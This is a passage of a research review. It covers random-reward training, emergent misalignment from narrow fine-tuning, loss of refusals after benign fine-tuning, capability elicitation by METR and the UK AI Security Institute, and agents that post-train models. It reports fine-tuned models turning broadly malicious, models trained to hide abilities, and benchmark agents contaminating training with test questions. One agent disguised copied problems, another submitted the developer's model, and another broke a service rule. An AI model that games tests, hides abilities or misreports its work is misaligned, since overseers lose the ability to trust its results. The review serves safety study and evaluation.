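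Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with another, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. Because both versions trained on the same answers, the quality of the answers cannot explain this difference.

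Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the later version's gains cannot come from memorised test questions. When the model wrote its own answers during training, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting point of 13.5%. This is the best evidence so far that random rewards can work without leaked test questions, and it comes from OLMo, where they had seemed not to work. The new problems may still resemble the task-focused data, so the model's familiarity with this type of problem could have helped.

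The effect was also inconsistent. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average. Across 12 saved versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three. Correct rewards were much more reliable. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

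In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A version of OLMo-2 that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run passed 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so training must have made it more ready to use what it already knew. They acknowledge that the change may be shallow, such as producing answers more reliably.

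As of late 2026, the leak remains a good explanation for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot be the general explanation. Nobody has established what else is involved or how to predict which models will respond.

A team can still guard against misleading results by finding the best prompt for the untrained model and measuring every gain from there. It can then test on new questions and, if the method is meant to be general, on a second family of models. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the ICML conference also recommends training with useless rewards as a control. With that control, Shao and colleagues could have credited about 8 of the 29 points in their experiment to correct rewards. Because runs with random rewards vary so much, the control needs several runs too.

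## Unintended effects of fine-tuning

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to do one task better can change how it does other tasks. It may lose old skills, stop refusing dangerous requests or, more surprisingly, give hostile answers on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Optimised prompts can also break requirements that nobody scored, but people can read a prompt to see what changed, which they can't do with billions of weights.

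### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; first released in February 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning or comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. An LLM judge marked as misaligned 20% of its answers to eight such questions, and none of the original model's. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

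In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it did not become malicious elsewhere. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing such requests, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

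The rates depend heavily on the questions. The researchers picked the eight questions for bringing out interesting behaviour. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Format also matters, since asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

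Training on wrong advice, like training on bad code, can make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on generated wrong advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. Wrong answers written by people had a weaker effect, causing broad misalignment only when the model also became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. A company whose staff made ordinary mistakes in its training data therefore probably faces a smaller risk than the headline rates suggest.

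### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for what the training had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They examined the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they studied. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

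Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual role. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes one such feature, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models without making them incoherent.

These results suggest that training on bad answers changes which character the model plays, and that this character then appears on every subject. This would explain why it matters whether the user asked for insecure code, since a helpful teacher and a saboteur could write the same program. The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can control the behaviour, at least in GPT-4o. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found some sign of a common mechanism elsewhere. It ranked the attention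 heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in the behaviour, and three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tune it studied. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that another proposed internal sign, a sudden shift in the matrices LoRA adds, did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

Explanations are most useful when they allow predictions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on test questions before a narrow fine-tune to predict its alignment scores afterwards. This is promising, but someone still has to think of the right questions.

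### Replications and remedies

In the largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one seed. The effect tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only open chat models tested that had more than 200 billion parameters.

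That size is not a general threshold. Betley and colleagues had found the effect of insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they cite work that produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned by their measure, though some of the test questions concerned safety and harm and so overlapped with the training. The strongest models in these two studies date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026.

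Schreiber and Goldstein argue that teams can avoid the problem by stopping training early. They saved versions of each model throughout training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that version had learned 93% of the task. But the right time to stop was hard to predict. For Qwen3-235B, that version had learned 97% of the task with one random seed and 75% with the other. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real. Commercial services may not offer saved versions, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

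Another remedy is to add harmless data. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code fully suppressed the misalignment. Rao and colleagues found that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for response length, so some of the apparent recovery may be a change of style.

Harmless data can also hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models on plain questions and again with a cue that resembled the training data:

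| Training data | Cue | Misaligned, plain | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | "I feel bored on a fishing trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
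| Insecure code that the user asked for (GPT-4.1) | A note about preparing a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

All rows except the last concern GPT-4o. With the cue present, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% hardly changed the rate, so diluting the bad data mainly made the misbehavior depend on the cue. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than dilution. The last row qualifies the result of the original control experiment, in which models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code had seemed safe.

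### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found this effect with commonly used datasets, although harmful data weakened safety more. The problem persisted in *RefusalGuard* (2026), where ordinary LoRA training on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

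After harmless fine-tuning, models seem to still recognise harmful requests but refuse fewer of them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters. Even where refusals had weakened, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns this recognition into a refusal. That would explain why refusals are easy to damage and easy to restore.

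It is hard to predict which fine-tunes will cause this damage. Only some of the 138 models refused less. Screening the data for harmful content offers limited protection because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes, harmless examples can also weaken safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tunes of a small Llama model that differed only in random seed also differed in harmfulness.

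### Forgetting earlier skills

Researchers call the loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that one can predict it from how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. They measure this distance on prompts from the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

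Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the fine-tuned one. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and two fine-tunes both cut the error rate from 10% to 1%:

| | Original | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| Another correct answer | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Distance $D$ (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 2.33 |

Fine-tune A resembles reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own successful answers more likely. Fine-tune B resembles supervised training on examples that all happen to use the second answer. Fine-tune B moves the model 16 times as far as fine-tune A does, without making it any more accurate.

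Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved general benchmark scores much better than supervised fine-tuning. They then studied a small image-classification network, which they could train to completion. There, the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, this distance explained 71%.

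The best evidence that distance matters more than the training method is that, in the small network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the distance led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning stays close is slightly less direct, because it concerns a different quantity, the KL divergence with $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ swapped. That quantity predicted forgetting almost as well (93%).

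Independent tests support the comparison between methods more than the precise law relating distance to forgetting. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and made it lose the most earlier skill, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, largely preserved that skill. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also left more of a model's internal circuits intact, although the model learned the new task more slowly. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting across its models and tasks, so distance accounted for about 27% of the variation, and a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting.

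How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma forgot much more than Qwen3-14B, whose own answers were presumably closer to the examples. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. A team worried about forgetting can therefore sample answers from its own model and train on the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an online version of this method, which samples new answers at every training step, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

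### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a useful habit together with an unwanted one. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted habit to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals.

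Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This fits the training loss, which pushes a token's score up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the first Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

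Inoculation with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training also greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, including insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code, so inoculation limited the spread of the behaviour but did not remove it. The prompt had to describe the problem, as a similar instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect. The word "malicious" also worked better than "evil".

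A team can partly predict which instruction will work by testing candidates on the original model before paying for any training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions inoculate better when they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly.

The main weakness of inoculation is that some prompts can still bring out the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question used the format of those examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut the rate to 1% or less in most runs. Restoring that instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the behaviour back. The results varied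 a lot between seeds, and a different inoculation instruction left far fewer prompts that triggered the behaviour.

The triggers are hard to guess from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived a behaviour produced activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that similarity in activations predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording. A later variant, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), marks the bad data with an invented token and has the same weakness.

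The inoculation prompt triggers misalignment somewhat less often when the model is trained on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt then triggered broad misalignment in 11.6% of replies if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if another model had. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of production models, where the model also learns from its own attempts. The study did not test reinforcement learning.

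### Checks before and after a fine-tune

No single check covers all these effects.

| When | Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Read and filter the training data | Harmless examples that weaken refusals, and traits that no reader can see |
| Before | Run every later test on the original model | Anything the tests do not cover |
| During | Test several saved versions | Damage that appears together with the new skill |
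| During | Measure the KL distance on new-task prompts | Which skills the model is losing |
| After | Rerun general benchmarks | Lost skills outside the benchmarks |
| After | Send harmful requests and count refusals | Malicious answers to harmless questions |
| After | Ask varied open-ended questions | Misbehaviour that needs a cue |
| After | Repeat those questions in the format of the training data, with any inoculation prompt | Cues that nobody thought of |
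| After | Compare with a copy trained on clean data | Damage that both copies share |

Even careful reading of the training data can miss traits that a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

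A single misalignment rate on the open-ended questions can hide important differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They also warn that common tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

Rare failures need many answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at a rate $p$, a team needs

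$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

independent answers. At the 0.41% that remained after training on 10,000 harmless chats, that is about 730 answers, all with the right cue. In that experiment, the failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so a team that repeated one of the other six 730 times would probably have found nothing. Asking many different questions is a better use of the same budget.

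## Judging whether a model's full ability has been drawn out

Tests can miss an ability that a model has. A model that does badly on a hacking test, for example, may be weak at hacking, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Someone with better methods could then find a dangerous ability after the model's release that nobody had prepared for. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can already do or can easily learn to do.

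Let $S(m)$ be the model's score with method $m$, which may combine a prompt, tools and light fine-tuning. If $M_b$ is the set of methods that somebody with resources $b$ could find and run, the gap between reachable and tested ability is

$$G(b) = \max_{m \in M_b} S(m) - S(m_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose testers get a model to score 20% on a test, a casual user could get 25%, and a skilled team with a month to work could get 45%. The testers' result is 5 points below what the user could get and 25 below what the team could get. Nobody can try every method, so a test score is a lower limit on what the model can do, and testers have to judge how much higher a score to allow for.

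### What prompting, tools and light training once added

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such gains in a common unit. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with a new technique as a model trained with compute $C'$ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

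| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
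| Post-training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took their figures mostly from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves, so the figures probably favour the techniques. Many of the figures are lower limits. A technique's gain on one kind of test is also worth less than the same gain from a bigger model, because a bigger model tends to improve at everything. The figures are also dated, since developers now train models to reason and use tools before release. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that the programs people build around models have become much more complex since 2023, so new gains may have replaced the old ones.

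The 2023 paper showed that improving a finished model is cheap. Far more people can afford to do it than can afford to train a leading model, and the developer can't foresee everything they will try. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

### How METR and the UK institute test

METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published guidelines for finding most of the reachable ability without doing all the work that an outsider might. Testers use one set of tasks for development and another for the final score. They begin by giving the model the best available tools and at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. They then read its failures on the development tasks and sort them into three kinds:

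| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it even in the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then accept what remains |
| Trade-off: a fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

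METR's advice is that testers may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all the major types of failure or the five most important. This gives a team a definite stopping point, but the number five is arbitrary. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Counting a spurious failure as a success may overstate what the model can do. That is the safer error when testing for danger, but a company choosing a model for its customers would rather underestimate what the model can do.

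Whether to fine-tune further depends on who might change the model. If its weights are public, or someone could steal them, testers have to assume that somebody will fine-tune it. METR also wants active elicitation because a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying skill. When researchers deliberately trained models to hide an ability, as in *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning recovered the ability more reliably than prompting did. Outside testers increasingly need the developer's help to fine-tune a model. OpenAI, for example, has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

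The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), it asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a small pilot and record both failed and successful attempts, so that other teams don't repeat the failures. It also asks them to consider which techniques a given attacker could use. Some criminals may only be able to type into a chat window, while others can build a system of several agents. These attackers have different values of $b$ in the formula above.

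*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on avoiding tuning to the test, drawing on AISI's protocol. It recommends using two to five questions for informal exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls using the same questions for tuning and reporting "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The proportions are only a starting point, and they work poorly for small tests. With 100 questions, about 25 remain for the final score, and a model that gets half of them right has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

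To report the remaining doubt, the network asks testers to publish scores with their uncertainty and to log every change they made, why they made it and what effect it had. METR goes further and asks its testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score, which is the most useful of these checks because it can prove the first team wrong.

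### How much further effort adds

METR (2024) also ran an experiment to estimate how large the margin should be. It gave versions of GPT-4 the same simple program for using a computer and tested them on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a hard science question. The pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38%.

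METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well, but the evidence is thin. Each of the last two scores has a margin of error of 6 points, so if we treat them as independent, the true gain between them could be anything from zero to about 16 points. METR may also have overestimated the first jump, since it spent only a day or two on prompting the pretrained model.

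METR (2026) later tested whether popular commercial programs for running agents would draw out more of a model's ability than its own programs did. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's simplest program, and GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

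AISI's largest published elicitation experiment did find big gains from larger token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with 12 to 100 tasks from each. Every model had five attempts at each task under each of two conditions:

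1. The software told the model only that it had saved the answer.
2. The software told the model whether the answer was right, or gave it a partial score on the medical questions.

In both conditions the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. It had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, at least ten times the usual limit, and summarised its earlier work when the context grew too long. The researchers added results from two of AISI's hacking tests, which AISI had run in nearly the same way with up to 100 million tokens.

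Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software tasks by about 25%. On the medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The effect was larger on hacking tasks. AISI estimates how long a task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so anyone who tested only at the lower budget would have badly underestimated them.

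Some of these scores don't reflect what an ordinary user would get. Telling the model whether its attempt worked is realistic for hacking tasks, because a hacker finds out whether a break-in succeeded. Someone who asks an expert question usually can't check the answer, so the scores without feedback are a better guide. The mathematics results also rest on only 12 problems.

AISI now tests at several budgets and looks for the point at which a model stops solving new tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That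 budget can be too low for a safety test. If a $2 run succeeds 20% of the time and a $10 run 30%, the costs per success are $10 and about $33, but an attacker who needs one of the harder tasks solved would pay the higher price.

### Agents that fine-tune models

Elicitation takes many hours of skilled work, some of which can be automated. Prompt optimisers already search for prompts, and *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the fine-tuning too. An agent gets a small pretrained model, one benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, but no training data or code. The test covers four models and seven benchmarks, and compares the agent's version of each model with the one its developer post-trained.

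In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at programming, starting from a score of zero. Claude first tried training it on 203,178 examples, but the run hit its time limit after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and Gemma reached 29%. After another round of training on 30,000 examples, it reached 37%. Claude's own API calls cost $4.62.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' versions scored 51.1%. Much of that gain needed no training. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples, which helped because the models' main trouble was answering in the right format. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

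Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, gives these scores for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (BFCL) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
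| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the developer's version. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and scores on single benchmarks can vary widely: in the March tests, GPT-5.2's tool-use score had a standard deviation of 41 points. The agents also have an easier task than the developers because each model they train needs to do well on only one benchmark.

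Scores also depend on the program that runs the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, although Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. METR's finding that the choice of program makes little difference therefore doesn't hold for every task. Several teams have since raised scores by giving the agent a more structured way to plan, prepare data and keep records, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). So even these scores may understate what the agents can do.

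### How the agents cheated

Rank and colleagues forbade agents to train on the test questions or submit a different model. They used a language model to inspect each run's code and gave detected cheats the untrained model's score. In a later batch of agents, this inspection raised 23 flags for contamination:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code saying that this was to overfit.
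- Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.
- Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke another rule, which allowed agents to use OpenAI's service only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a run, it wrote that it must not use the service to generate training data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

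Opus 4.6 scored highest and was also flagged for cheating most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, but one agent is little evidence for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored second highest, had no flags.

The cheating also casts some doubt on the best-known success. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a tool-use benchmark, where Google's version scored 67%. The same agent often trained on that benchmark's test questions, which the public dataset labels "train". The 89% run presumably passed inspection, but the inspector can make mistakes. A team that lets an agent fine-tune a model should keep the final test where the agent cannot access it.

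### Agents that choose the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include fine-tuning models, selecting pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. *TasteVal* keeps its tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

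They recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same programming agent and the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. To compare a model with that attempt, they take the lower of the two final scores, $s$, and compute

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{computing the model needed to reach } s}$$

If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven tasks it did not refuse. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

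This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments at least as well as these experts under these conditions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged its runs but kept only the best human run. The exact multiplier is much less certain, because it varies enormously between tasks. It also measures only speed. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has taken more than 14 months to double.

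The tasks are also easier than most research because every experiment gets a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

### Better results or better understanding?

An agent can find a good recipe without anyone learning why it works. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final solutions by models and found no component that was new to the literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The experts invented nothing either, and 92% of their solutions were combinations or tuned versions of known recipes. Neither group had much reason to try something new, because the contest was for the highest score in 40 hours.

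A more telling difference is how they handled chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical training runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. A model can beat the experts this way even if nobody can tell from its record which changes mattered.

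Prediction is one test of a systematic practice, and models have made measurable progress on it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a proposed experiment and the earlier results from the same run, then asked them to predict the score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures. They can evidently predict something about what will work, but the test does not measure whether they could explain their predictions or whether the same predictions would hold for another model.

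Automation makes the missing experiments affordable. For the price of one expert's attempt, a team could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and use some of those runs to repeat the best recipe with new seeds, remove its parts one by one and try it on a second model. The team would have to ask for these experiments explicitly, because an agent told only to raise the score has little reason to find out why it rose.
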